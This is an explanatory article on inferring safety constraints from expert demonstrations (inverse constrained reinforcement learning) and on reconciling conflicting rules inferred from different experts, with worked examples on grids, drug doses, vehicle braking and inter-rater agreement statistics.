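# Reconciling Conflicting Safety Rules Inferred from Different Experts' Demonstrations

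## How a safety rule is inferred from what an expert does

Constraint inference is the task of using records of how a skilled person acts to work out what that person treats as forbidden. It is also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Researchers develop it for robots, self-driving cars and medical decision aids because people who do such jobs well follow many unwritten safety rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of highway merging, where the right gap between two cars depends on speed, traffic and weather and is hard to put into a formula.

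Fourteen of the eighteen methods that survey lists deal with a single expert. When a machine infers rules from several experts' records, the rules often conflict, and someone has to decide what the machine may do. That decision depends on what an inferred rule is and how much evidence supports it, and both are easiest to see with one expert.

### Situations, actions, rewards and prohibitions

Researchers usually model the expert's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, a person or machine is in some situation, called a state, takes an action, and moves to a new state. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and the action. Each step also earns a reward, a number that measures progress towards a goal. If the goal is to arrive by the shortest route, for example, the reward could be minus one for every metre walked. A policy is a rule that specifies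 which action to take in each state. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them.

A prohibition removes some of the available options. Scobee and Sastry (2019) illustrate this with a car in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on which much of the later work builds. A generic model of driving might include speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s², but the law on a particular road forbids speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine cannot manage more than 4 m/s². No recorded trip of that car on that road will exceed either limit. Both limits appear in the data in the same form, so an inferred prohibition may reflect danger, the law, or just something the expert was unable to do.

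An expert's avoidance of a risky option can be modelled as a prohibition or as a lower reward, but Liu and colleagues show with a small example that the two can produce different behaviour when the task changes. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and the second shortest earns 9, yet the expert always takes the second. Prohibiting the shortest path reproduces this behaviour, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which lowers that path's value to 8.5. In a place where the second path earns only 8, a machine that learned the penalty takes the shortest path, while one that learned the prohibition still avoids it. This is a strong reason to learn prohibitions when safety rules must still hold after the task changes.

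### From avoidance to prohibition

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) states the idea on which the field rests. If an expert does a task safely and as efficiently as the rules permit, then every more efficient way of doing it must break a rule. Any more efficient way that the expert passed up is therefore a clue to what the rules forbid.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) includes a cartoon of two bridges leading towards a goal. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The machine trains in a simulator without the lion, so it heads for the lower bridge. If it saw the expert take the longer route, it could conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge, without knowing what.

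Nearly all the methods take the expert's goal, or reward, as given and infer only the prohibitions. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* that it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward, or both. For example, a person who walks around a lawn may be obeying a sign or may like the flower bed. If we assume that their only goal is to arrive quickly, the flower bed cannot explain the detour, which suggests a rule against crossing the lawn.

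Once the goal is set, the machine infers the rules in rounds. It first plans how to pursue the goal with no hidden rules, then compares its plan with the demonstrations. If the plan gains an advantage by going somewhere the expert never went, the machine adds a rule against going there. It then plans again under the new rule, and may find another shortcut the expert didn't take, which it also forbids. The rounds end when the machine's behaviour matches the expert's.

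### The likelihood, worked on nine cells

Usually several prohibitions would account for the same detour. Scobee and Sastry gave a principled way to choose among them. They borrowed a model of imperfect experts that Brian Ziebart and colleagues had published in 2008, known as the maximum-entropy model. A trajectory that breaks no constraint has a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, and a trajectory that breaks one has probability zero:

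$$P(\xi \mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}\;\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)}{Z(C)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $R(\xi)$ is its total reward and $C$ is the set of prohibitions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C(\xi)$ equals 1 if the trajectory avoids everything in $C$ and 0 otherwise. $Z(C)$ is the sum of the numerators over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ measures how closely the expert pursues the reward. When $\beta$ is zero the expert behaves randomly, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser.

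If the demonstrations are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the most likely $C$ is the one that maximizes the product. As long as $C$ forbids nothing the expert did, it does not affect the numerators, which contain only the rewards the expert earned. It changes only the denominator, $Z(C)$, and a smaller $Z(C)$ makes the product larger. The best set of prohibitions therefore removes as much probability as possible from the routes the expert did not take, while leaving every demonstrated route open.

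Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination of prohibitions is allowed, the highest-scoring one always forbids everything the expert did not do. To avoid this, they add one small prohibition at a time, each covering a single situation, action or feature of the environment, and stop when another would improve the score only slightly. This search can miss the best combination, but after two rounds it has removed at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of prohibitions could remove. With more rounds, it is still guaranteed to remove more than 63% of what the best combination of the same size could.

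A three-by-three grid illustrates the calculation. A walker starts in the middle cell of the left column and wants to reach the middle cell of the right column. Each move goes up, down, left or right and gives a reward of −1. To keep the sum short, the example includes only the seven routes that take at most four moves and visit no cell twice. One runs straight through the centre in two moves, for a total reward of −2. The other six take four moves, for −4: one follows the top edge, one follows the bottom edge, and four combine part of an edge with the centre.

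With $\beta = 1$, the straight route has weight $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ and each longer route has weight $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$, so $Z \approx 0.245$. A walker with no hidden rules would go straight across 55% of the time and take each longer route 7.5% of the time. The expert walks along the top edge, which rules out a prohibition on any cell in the top row and leaves four candidates.

| Cell to forbid | Routes removed | Probability removed | Probability of the expert's route afterwards |
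|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 7 | 0% | 7.5% |
| Centre | 5 of 7 | 85% | 50% |
| Bottom middle | 3 of 7 | 22% | 9.6% |
| Bottom left | 2 of 7 | 15% | 8.8% |
| Bottom right | 2 of 7 | 15% | 8.8% |

The centre wins easily. Two routes survive, along the top and along the bottom, and each has a probability of one half.

The algorithm should stop here, but with a single demonstration it does not. Its stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions, in this case the recorded routes and the predicted ones. Scobee and Sastry kept adding prohibitions as long as each one narrowed the gap by more than 0.1. Forbidding any cell in the bottom row would raise the probability of the expert's route from 50% to 100% and narrow the gap by 0.69. The algorithm therefore forbids a cell in that row as well, although the expert may just have picked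 one of two equally good detours. This is a false prohibition, meaning a safe action that the rule forbids.

One more demonstration, along the bottom, would prevent the error. Ten demonstrations that all went along the top would make the second prohibition more believable, since a walker with no preference between the routes would go along the top ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries. The stopping rule doesn't account for this, because it depends only on the proportion of demonstrations that took each route. However, Scobee and Sastry found in their simulations that false prohibitions became rarer with more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred rules could fit the records closely and still contain many false prohibitions.

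### What the method recovers

Their main simulation used a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations. The algorithm found prohibitions of all three types, on a feature, an action and individual cells, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed, and its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban. When a missed prohibition covers a dangerous action, the inferred rule allows that action.

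Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking across a room around an obstacle. They estimated the reward from walks through the same space when it was empty, then looked for cells that people had begun to avoid. The algorithm detected the obstacle in the middle of the room but marked only some of its cells as forbidden, enough to make a path through the others unlikely. It also marked three empty cells as forbidden.

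The algorithm can learn a prohibition only if every demonstration respects it, so one careless trajectory is enough to keep it from learning a rule that a hundred others obey. This limitation matters a good deal when there is more than one expert, because a single trajectory from an expert with laxer standards has the same effect.

Checking cells one by one is impossible when situations vary continuously, as they do for a robot arm or a car. Anwar and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to give each pair of situation and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). Training alternates between teaching a policy to collect reward within the current prohibitions and updating the network to raise its scores along the expert's trajectories and lower them along the policy's. An additional term in the training objective pulls all scores towards 1 to keep prohibitions few.

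In this version, as the policy improves, it enters many of the same situations as the expert, and the two adjustments then work against each other. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, warn that the network can end up forbidding situations that the expert entered safely.

### Hard and soft constraints

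A hard constraint must hold in every trajectory, while a soft constraint need only hold on average. Gaurav and colleagues explain the difference with the rule "do not use more than 3 units of energy". If four trips use 2, 2, 3 and 4 units, the average is 2.75, so the trips satisfy the soft version, but the fourth trip breaks the hard one. Formally, each action has a cost, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget. A budget of zero makes the constraint hard because it rules out any action with a positive cost, and a budget above zero makes it soft.

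Hard constraints suit safety rules when an action's results are predictable. When chance plays a part, the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero, and Gaurav and colleagues argue that hard constraints are then inadequate. This problem appears in real treatment records. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) inferred constraints from how physicians treated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Vasopressors, which raise these patients' blood pressure, are typically given at 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and earlier research links doses above 0.75 to higher mortality. The physicians still exceeded 0.75 in 2.27% of cases.

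A method that requires every demonstration to obey the rule would not infer a limit at 0.75 from those records. A soft constraint can represent "almost never", but it limits how often something happens and does not determine whether a given dose is allowed for a given patient. Experts can directly contradict each other only about hard prohibitions.

### Doing and not doing are unequal evidence

An expert's demonstrations show which actions the expert allowed, but they show much less about actions the expert never took. The expert may consider such an action dangerous, may have had no use for it, or may never have been in a situation where it came up.

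*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) makes the asymmetry exact by sorting actions into three classes. Actions that the expert takes are consistent with the rules. Actions that the expert does not take, though they would earn more, must violate a constraint. Actions that the expert does not take and that would earn no more are "non-critical", and their absence does not imply a prohibition. The third class is usually large. It contains the diagonal move in Scobee and Sastry's grid and, on the nine cells above, the bottom edge. When an untaken route would earn equal reward, as in these cases, the paper's informal sketch counts it as a violation, but its formal condition counts it as non-critical.

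Even the second class depends on strong assumptions. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) prove that if the expert's trajectory is the best the rules permit, any alternative that earns more must break a constraint. They do not expect this condition to hold exactly in practice, because a good but imperfect expert will sometimes overlook a better alternative that is safe. Chou and colleagues allow for this by setting a margin and treating an alternative as suspicious only if it is better than the expert's trajectory by more than that margin.

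That result shows only that a shortcut breaks a rule somewhere, so a shortcut of twenty steps may contain one forbidden step and nineteen allowed ones. Chou and colleagues' method therefore treats every cell on a demonstrated path as safe and at least one cell on each more efficient path as unsafe. Identifying which cells are unsafe takes several demonstrations that cross the area in different ways.

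Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a forbidden region such reasoning can recover. Their program makes small random changes to the expert's recorded actions, simulates the results, and presumes that the variants that earn more reward are violations, so nobody has to act unsafely to collect data. In four simulated mazes, they compared the inferred region with the true one by dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. The average was 0.707, against 0.425 for an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe behaviour. This is a large improvement, but the inferred region still differed substantially from the true one, even under the favourable conditions of one consistent rule, a known reward and near-optimal demonstrations.

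The designer has to choose how to treat what the expert never did. Peng and Billard label everything in the demonstrations as allowed and leave the rest unlabelled. They then treat points on trajectories with suspiciously high reward as forbidden if they lie further than a set distance from anything the expert did. If that distance is zero, the method forbids nearly every unvisited situation, and if it is large, the method misses real dangers. They concede that the distance is tricky to choose, and that some such setting is generally inevitable because infinitely many rules fit the same demonstrations.

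A similar but less obvious choice in the neural-network methods is to multiply the scores of all the steps in a trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, observe that a single unfamiliar step can then make the whole trajectory count as unsafe, which makes the machine very cautious. They also describe the opposite failure, in which the machine takes steps with scores near 0.5, despite the risk, because they lead to a high reward.

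### Three doctors and one drug

A small example lets the reader follow a disagreement between experts in detail. Its numbers are invented, describe no real drug, and are not medical advice.

A drug comes in dose steps from 1 to 10. The action is the choice of dose, and the situation is whether the patient has an arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. Real records would need a far richer description of the situation. Fang and colleagues found that physicians gave different doses to patients in the same current condition because the patients' histories differed. Three doctors, A, B and C, have each treated many patients with and without arrhythmias, and each has used every dose in the ranges below.

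| | Dr A | Dr B | Dr C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrhythmia | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 8 |
| Arrhythmia | 1 to 6 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 3 |

To infer prohibitions from these ranges, we assume that each doctor wants to relieve symptoms with as few side effects as possible. We also assume that patients vary so much that, without further rules, every dose from 1 to 10 would be best for somebody. If a doctor never gives a dose to a group of patients, this suggests that a rule forbids it for them. Dr A's records suggest a prohibition on doses 7 to 10 for everyone. Dr B's suggest a prohibition on 9 and 10 for everyone, and on 1 to 3 for patients with an arrhythmia. Dr C's suggest a prohibition on 9 and 10 for ordinary patients, and on doses of 4 and above for patients with an arrhythmia.

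The goal matters most for inferring Dr B's lower limit. If relief were the only goal and always increased with dose, doses 1 to 3 would provide less relief than the doses Dr B used. They would belong to the non-critical class, so the fact that Dr B never used them would not be evidence of a rule.

Drs A and B have given dose 5 to patients with an arrhythmia, so they allow it. Dr C never has, so we can only infer that Dr C forbids it. That inference is weak if Dr C saw few patients for whom 5 would otherwise have been the best dose.

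## Checking whether the experts really disagree

Drs B and C seem to contradict each other about patients with an arrhythmia. Dr B gives them doses 4 to 8, while Dr C's records suggest a rule against any dose from 4 up. Before combining these rules or choosing between them, it is worth checking whether the two doctors would disagree about the same patient. Dr C may have seen almost no patients who needed a higher dose, may work in a clinic without a heart monitor, or may treat patients who also take an unrecorded drug. Each of these would produce the same conflict between the inferred rules but needs a different remedy.

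Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, list four reasons why experts give inconsistent labels: too little information, too little expertise, slips, and the subjectivity of the judgement. Their list comes from labelling data, where every expert can judge the same cases. Demonstrations add two further problems: experts act in different situations, and often with different equipment.

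### Coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant situations and actions that the demonstrations contain. Suppose Dr C has no rule against dose 5, and that 5 would be the best choice for one arrhythmia patient in ten. After ten such patients, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that Dr C has never given it. The chance falls to 4% after thirty patients and to 0.5% after fifty. These figures hold only if the patients are independent draws. If a colleague takes all the severe cases, Dr C could treat hundreds of people without meeting one who needs dose 5. The strength of the evidence for a rule therefore depends on how often the expert faced a choice in which the missing action would have been best, which the total number of records may not reflect.

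Recording an expert doing several tasks under the same rules can improve coverage. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen, where a helper should not break plates whether making toast or washing up. A second task takes the expert into some situations that the first never reached, which shows that those situations are allowed.

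Like the single-task methods, the multi-task algorithm alternates between planning and updating the constraint, but it trains a separate policy for each task and one constraint shared by all tasks. Each update considers only constraints that the expert obeyed in every task and picks the one that most penalizes the policies relative to the expert, summed over the tasks.

Kim and colleagues tested constraint learning in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot and ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. They also learned a separate constraint for each task and merged the ten by averaging or by taking the highest value in each cell, but neither method produced a usable map. A single constraint trained on the demonstrations from all ten tasks came close to the real walls.

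The mergers that failed could also fail with several experts. Taking the highest value amounts to the union rule, which forbids whatever at least one of the constraints forbids, and averaging resembles a vote. Neither could repair constraints that were each inferred from too little coverage. Pooling all the experts' demonstrations would widen the coverage, but the method assumes that one constraint applies throughout, which is in doubt when there are several experts. If we pooled the records of Drs B and C, Dr B's use of dose 5 would erase any rule Dr C has against it. It is safer to have each expert demonstrate several tasks, infer one rule per expert from all of that expert's tasks, and only then compare the rules.

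How many tasks are enough depends on the aim. To recover a constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues' proof calls for as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of situation and action, each of them held back by the constraint. For nine cells with four moves each, that makes 36. A weaker aim is a rule that works well on average over tasks of the same kind, for which the required number of tasks $K$ is of the order

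$$K \sim \frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

where $T$ is the length of a task in steps, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error, $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidate constraints and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of tasks. An average of this kind gives little protection in a rare emergency, which may be just where two experts' rules conflict.

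### Knowing when there are enough demonstrations

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a direct check on whether the demonstrations suffice. The user chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the algorithm looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It scores how acceptable each trajectory is from 0 to 1 and uses a beta distribution to describe the uncertainty in that score. Instead of the average of such a distribution, which earlier methods used, it uses a lower value that the true score exceeds with the chosen probability.

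For example, suppose three demonstrations fully support a trajectory and nothing counts against it. The average score is 0.80, but the cautious value is 0.56. With thirty supporting demonstrations, they rise to 0.97 and 0.93. The rule therefore starts strict and relaxes as evidence accumulates.

The user also sets a minimum reward. If a policy trained under the strict rule earns less than this, there are too few demonstrations, and the user collects more. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations and a confidence level of 80%. Violations fell below the intended limit of 20% in all three cases, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. When they held the number at 150 and raised the confidence level from 30% to 90% in steps, both violations and reward went down. At a confidence level of 70%, however, one of their five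 simulated robots, a pendulum, kept exceeding the intended limit, breaking the constraint more than 30% of the time.

A designer could run this check on each expert separately. If Dr C's rule moves towards Dr B's as records accumulate, the conflict came from too little data. If it doesn't move, either Dr C does have that rule or the records still lack the patients whose treatment would show otherwise.

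### Choosing the next demonstration

Waiting for the right patients can take a long time, so it helps to ask for the missing case. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the algorithm choose what the expert demonstrates next. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm draws several plausible boundaries from this model and finds the most uncertain point on each. It then picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe route between them should pass close to that point. The expert travels the route, the algorithm updates the model, and the cycle repeats.

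For a simulated quadcopter, the resulting model classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. For a simpler wheeled vehicle and three differently shaped obstacles, accuracy was 99.6% to 100%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random starts and goals. Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles, where rules inferred from two experts are also most likely to differ.

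The demonstrators in these simulations were programs that computed efficient routes. The algorithm also accepted some start and goal points that it rated only 55% likely to be safe, and a few that it rated at 30%. Nobody could request real treatments at that level of risk, but a doctor can respond to a written case. The most useful case would be one where the inferred rules conflict, such as an arrhythmia patient for whom dose 5 looks best. If Dr C prescribes 5, the conflict disappears, provided Dr C would do the same with a real patient.

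### Equipment and ability

Good coverage alone is not enough to establish whether the experts really disagree. Yue and colleagues bound the error in an inferred constraint in terms of the error in the estimate of what the expert does and the error in the model of how the world responds. More demonstrations of the right kind reduce the first error. The second matters when experts use different equipment, because the same action can then have different results.

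In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations recovers what control engineers call the backward reachable tube, not just the failure set. For a car in a forest, the failure set is the set of states in which the car has already crashed. The tube includes those states and also the states in which the car has not yet crashed but is too close to a tree and moving too fast to be sure of avoiding it.

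Once inside the tube, a driver will crash whatever they do, so a driver who never crashes never enters it. The tube contains the failure set, so a driver who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set. Avoiding crashes and avoiding the tube therefore lead to the same behaviour, and we cannot tell them apart from safe demonstrations, however many we have. The full result also assumes a perfect algorithm and demonstrations that reach every safe state.

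The size of the tube depends on what the vehicle can do. Two drivers approaching a wall on a straight road may agree exactly that the danger is hitting the wall, but one drives a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and the other drives a loaded truck that can brake at 4 m/s². If we ignore reaction time, a vehicle with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, so its tube includes every position closer to the wall than that.

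| Speed | Car must keep at least | Truck must keep at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

The situation "40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s" can occur in the car driver's records but never in the truck driver's, so the inferred rules conflict. The union rule would forbid it, which is needlessly strict for the car. The intersection rule, which forbids only what every expert forbids, would allow it. A truck that checked only its present situation against the intersection rule would reach the 40-metre mark at full speed and then hit the wall. A planner that looked ahead using the truck's own brakes would avoid this by predicting that the truck was about to enter a forbidden zone it could not leave in time.

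Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of a simulated vehicle that had to get past a round obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. They applied Kim and colleagues' multi-task method to about 200 tasks for each version and compared the results with tubes computed directly from the equations of motion. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile vehicle had the larger one. Qadri and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to limited coverage. They also noted that researchers often test constraint inference on agile systems, for which the tube hardly extends beyond the obstacle, so the difference between the two is easy to overlook.

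As a remedy, they suggest learning a constraint for each kind of vehicle and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid, which should approximate the failure set, but they have not tested this. In the example, this method would return the car's zone, which still reaches 25 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. Shrinking the zone further would require vehicles with much better brakes. The method also assumes that all the experts are avoiding the same failures, which is part of what we want to find out.

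They also suggest describing situations by features that do not depend on the vehicle. Here one can divide the distance to the wall by the vehicle's stopping distance. Both drivers then obey the same rule, that this ratio must be at least one. Whenever experts differ in equipment or skill, restating each rule relative to what that expert could do tests whether they really disagree. If Dr C's clinic has no heart monitor, for instance, the two doctors may share the rule "no dose above 3 for a patient with an arrhythmia unless someone is watching the heart rhythm".

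To do this, the designer needs a correct model of each expert's equipment. Zhang and colleagues simulate alternatives to the expert's actions, and they note as a limitation that the simulated dynamics can be wrong away from the demonstrations. If a program simulated the truck with the car's brakes, late braking would look like a safe way to save time, and the program would wrongly infer an additional rule from the truck driver's early braking.

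### Context missing from the record

Two experts can also appear to disagree because the record leaves out something they both took into account. Suppose most of Dr C's arrhythmia patients take a second heart drug that makes higher doses dangerous, and few of Dr B's do. Both doctors may follow the same rule about the combination, but if nobody recorded the second drug, Dr B will seem to allow dose 5 and Dr C to avoid it for patients who look alike in the data.

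In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for missing information of this kind. The test is designed for prediction, so it only partly applies to constraint inference. They studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, whom physicians either admitted to hospital or sent home. Hospitals can estimate the risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The score does not include blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, and a patient's health record may not mention them either, but a physician can ask the patient about them.

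The test pairs patients who are identical on the nine facts and swaps the decisions about them. If physicians relied only on those facts and chance, the swapped decisions would fit the patients' later outcomes as well as the real ones did. Among 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps made the fit worse, 2 made it better, and the rest changed nothing. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a thousand times, so the physicians were using information that the nine facts did not contain.

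The physicians were not more accurate overall. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the physicians, and would have caught 98% of those who needed care, versus 99%. An expert whose decisions look worse than a formula's may still know something the formula leaves out, so poor accuracy is not a good reason to dismiss a conflicting rule as noise.

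The test shows that something is missing but not what, so the designer has to ask the experts what they looked at, record it and infer the rules again. Alur and colleagues also warn that they did not allow for decisions that change the outcome. This is a serious gap for drug doses, which doctors give to change the outcome. For treatment records, the test can at best suggest which cases to ask the experts about.

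### Slips and hidden repeats

Experts sometimes make different decisions about the same case. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* gives examples from medicine, forensics and weather forecasting. Researchers can detect this inconsistency by showing an expert the same case twice without saying so. In *Can we trust naked eye assessments of the capillary refill test*, observers watched films and estimated how many seconds colour took to return to the skin, and three of the cases appeared twice. Depending on the case, only 13% to 27% of the 15 doctors gave the same estimate both times. An exact match in seconds is a strict standard, but a safety rule with a sharp numerical limit requires the same precision.

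Raw percentages can mislead, because two people who answered at random would agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two sets of answers, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each one gives each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

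In a hypothetical example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, two obstetricians, A and C, judge 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate. Both call 6 abnormal and 11 normal, and C alone calls the other 3 abnormal. They agree on 17 of 20, so $p_o$ is 0.85. A calls 30% abnormal and C calls 45%, so by chance they would agree on "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of cases and on "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5%. That makes $p_e$ 0.52, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69.

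Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two experts. It uses the same formula, but $p_o$ is now the share of pairs of experts who agree, averaged over the cases, and $p_e$ comes from how often the whole group uses each answer. The three doctors' inferred rules cover 20 combinations of dose and condition. All three agree on 10 of these. On the other 10 they split two against one, so one pair in three agrees. This makes $p_o$ 0.67. Of the 60 judgments (three for each combination), 24, or 40%, are "forbidden", so $p_e$ is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa is then about 0.31, which is "fair" on the widely used Landis and Koch scale.

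The same statistic can measure how well experts agree with themselves. *Inter- and intra-observer agreement in the assessment of the cervical transformation zone* reports on five experts who judged the same images of the cervix in two rounds. The kappas between each expert's first and second rounds ranged from 0.345 to 0.728. The least consistent expert's kappas with the other four were between 0.10 and 0.30. Those low values are weak evidence that this expert applied a different standard, because the expert's own two rounds also agreed poorly.

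An expert may change an answer because the case is borderline, rather than because one of the answers was a slip. In *Nuclear medicine technologists are able to accurately determine when a myocardial perfusion*, a resident read a set of heart scans twice and changed 11 decisions about whether a patient needed a further scan. Six of the 11 were cases on which two physicians had also disagreed. A third physician reviewed all ten cases that had divided the two and sided with each of them five times. These look like borderline cases that a careful expert could decide either way, whereas a slip is more likely to turn up in a case that everyone else finds easy.

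### Why a low score does not identify the cause

Kappa is calculated only from the experts' answers, not their reasons. The three doctors' kappa would be 0.31 whether Dr C had too few patients, no heart monitor, an unrecorded drug to worry about or a firm rule against higher doses. In the obstetricians' example, C alone called three recordings abnormal and A was never alone in doing so, which suggests that C is stricter. If A had been alone on one recording and C on two, the pattern would look more like random error, but kappa would only fall from 0.69 to 0.68.

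Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose the obstetricians had both called one recording abnormal and 16 normal, with C alone calling three abnormal. They would still agree on 85% of the recordings, but chance agreement would rise to 77% and kappa would fall to 0.35. Aghajani and Asgarian (2019), in *Using a new interrater reliability method*, count this among kappa's major weaknesses. This dependence matters for safety rules because dangerous actions are often rare. If two experts both allow everything, the formula divides zero by zero. Two pairs of reviewers in *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management* had this problem because they agreed to exclude every article in their batch.

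A count of disagreements can include cases where one person gave no answer. In *Classifying the diagnosis of study participants in clinical trials*, pairs of students assigned diagnoses to 240 cases and disagreed completely on 75. In 39 of those, more than half, one student had judged the case too complex and referred it to an expert panel instead of giving a diagnosis. The same problem can arise when inferring prohibitions from demonstrations, because an expert who hands difficult patients to a colleague leaves records that look like a rule against treating them.

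It is therefore better to use kappa to find where experts conflict and then examine the individual cases. A conflict that remains after these checks may arise because the experts pursue different goals or disagree in principle.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too little coverage | The expert rarely faced a choice where the missing action was best, or the inferred rule relaxes as records accumulate | Record more tasks from the same expert, and request the disputed case |
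| Different equipment or ability | The conflict disappears when each rule is restated relative to what that expert could do | Infer a rule for each system, or use features that do not depend on the equipment |
| Missing context | The expert treats identical-looking cases differently, and the differences fit the outcomes | Ask what the expert looked at, record it and infer the rule again |
| Slip | The expert changes the answer on a hidden repeat of a case that others find easy | Repeat the case and discard the stray action |
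| Borderline case | Experts change their own answers on the same cases that divide them from each other | Treat the case as uncertain and seek more opinions |
| Different goals or principles | The conflict remains after all the other checks | Sort the demonstrations by goal, or keep the rules separate |

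## Sorting demonstrations by the rule or the goal behind them

Some conflicts remain after we check for coverage, equipment, missing context and slips. In these cases, the experts have different goals or follow different rules, so we have to group the demonstrations by goal or rule before reconciling the rules. This is hardest when nobody recorded who made each demonstration, as with traffic filmed from above a motorway.

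Liu and colleagues distinguish two cases, one in which several types of expert obey the same constraint while pursuing different rewards, and one in which each type obeys its own constraint. Multi-objective constraint inference (MOCI) handles the first case. Multi-modal inverse constrained reinforcement learning (MMICRL) handles the second and assumes that all experts pursue the same reward. Both methods start from an unlabelled mixture of demonstrations, and the same mixture can often be explained by either different rewards or different constraints.

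### Twenty walks and three explanations

Ann and Ben each cross the earlier three-by-three grid ten times. The grid has seven routes from left to right, and each move has a cost of 1. Ann always follows the top row and Ben the bottom row, but nobody recorded who made which walk.

Perhaps Ann and Ben both just want to arrive quickly but have different rules. Both forbid the centre, and Ann also forbids the bottom row and Ben the top row, which leaves each of them only one route.

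Perhaps Ann and Ben have different goals instead. The top row is grass and the bottom row is rock, and both walkers treat only the centre as forbidden. Ann gains 1 for every grass cell she enters, so the top route is worth −4 + 3 = −1 to her and the bottom route −4. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$, she is $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely to take the top route as the bottom one, so she takes it with a probability of 95%. Ben gains 1 for every rock cell instead, so he prefers the bottom route just as strongly.

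Alternatively, Ann and Ben could be the same type of walker. Both would forbid the centre and have no preference between grass and rock, and each would pick one of the two remaining routes at random.

| Explanation | Ann forbids | Ben forbids | Chance that an unsigned walk follows the top | Chance of all 20 walks if we know who made each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different rules | Centre, bottom row | Centre, top row | 50% | 100% |
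| Different goals | Centre | Centre | 50% | 38% |
| One type | Centre | Centre | 50% | 0.0001% |

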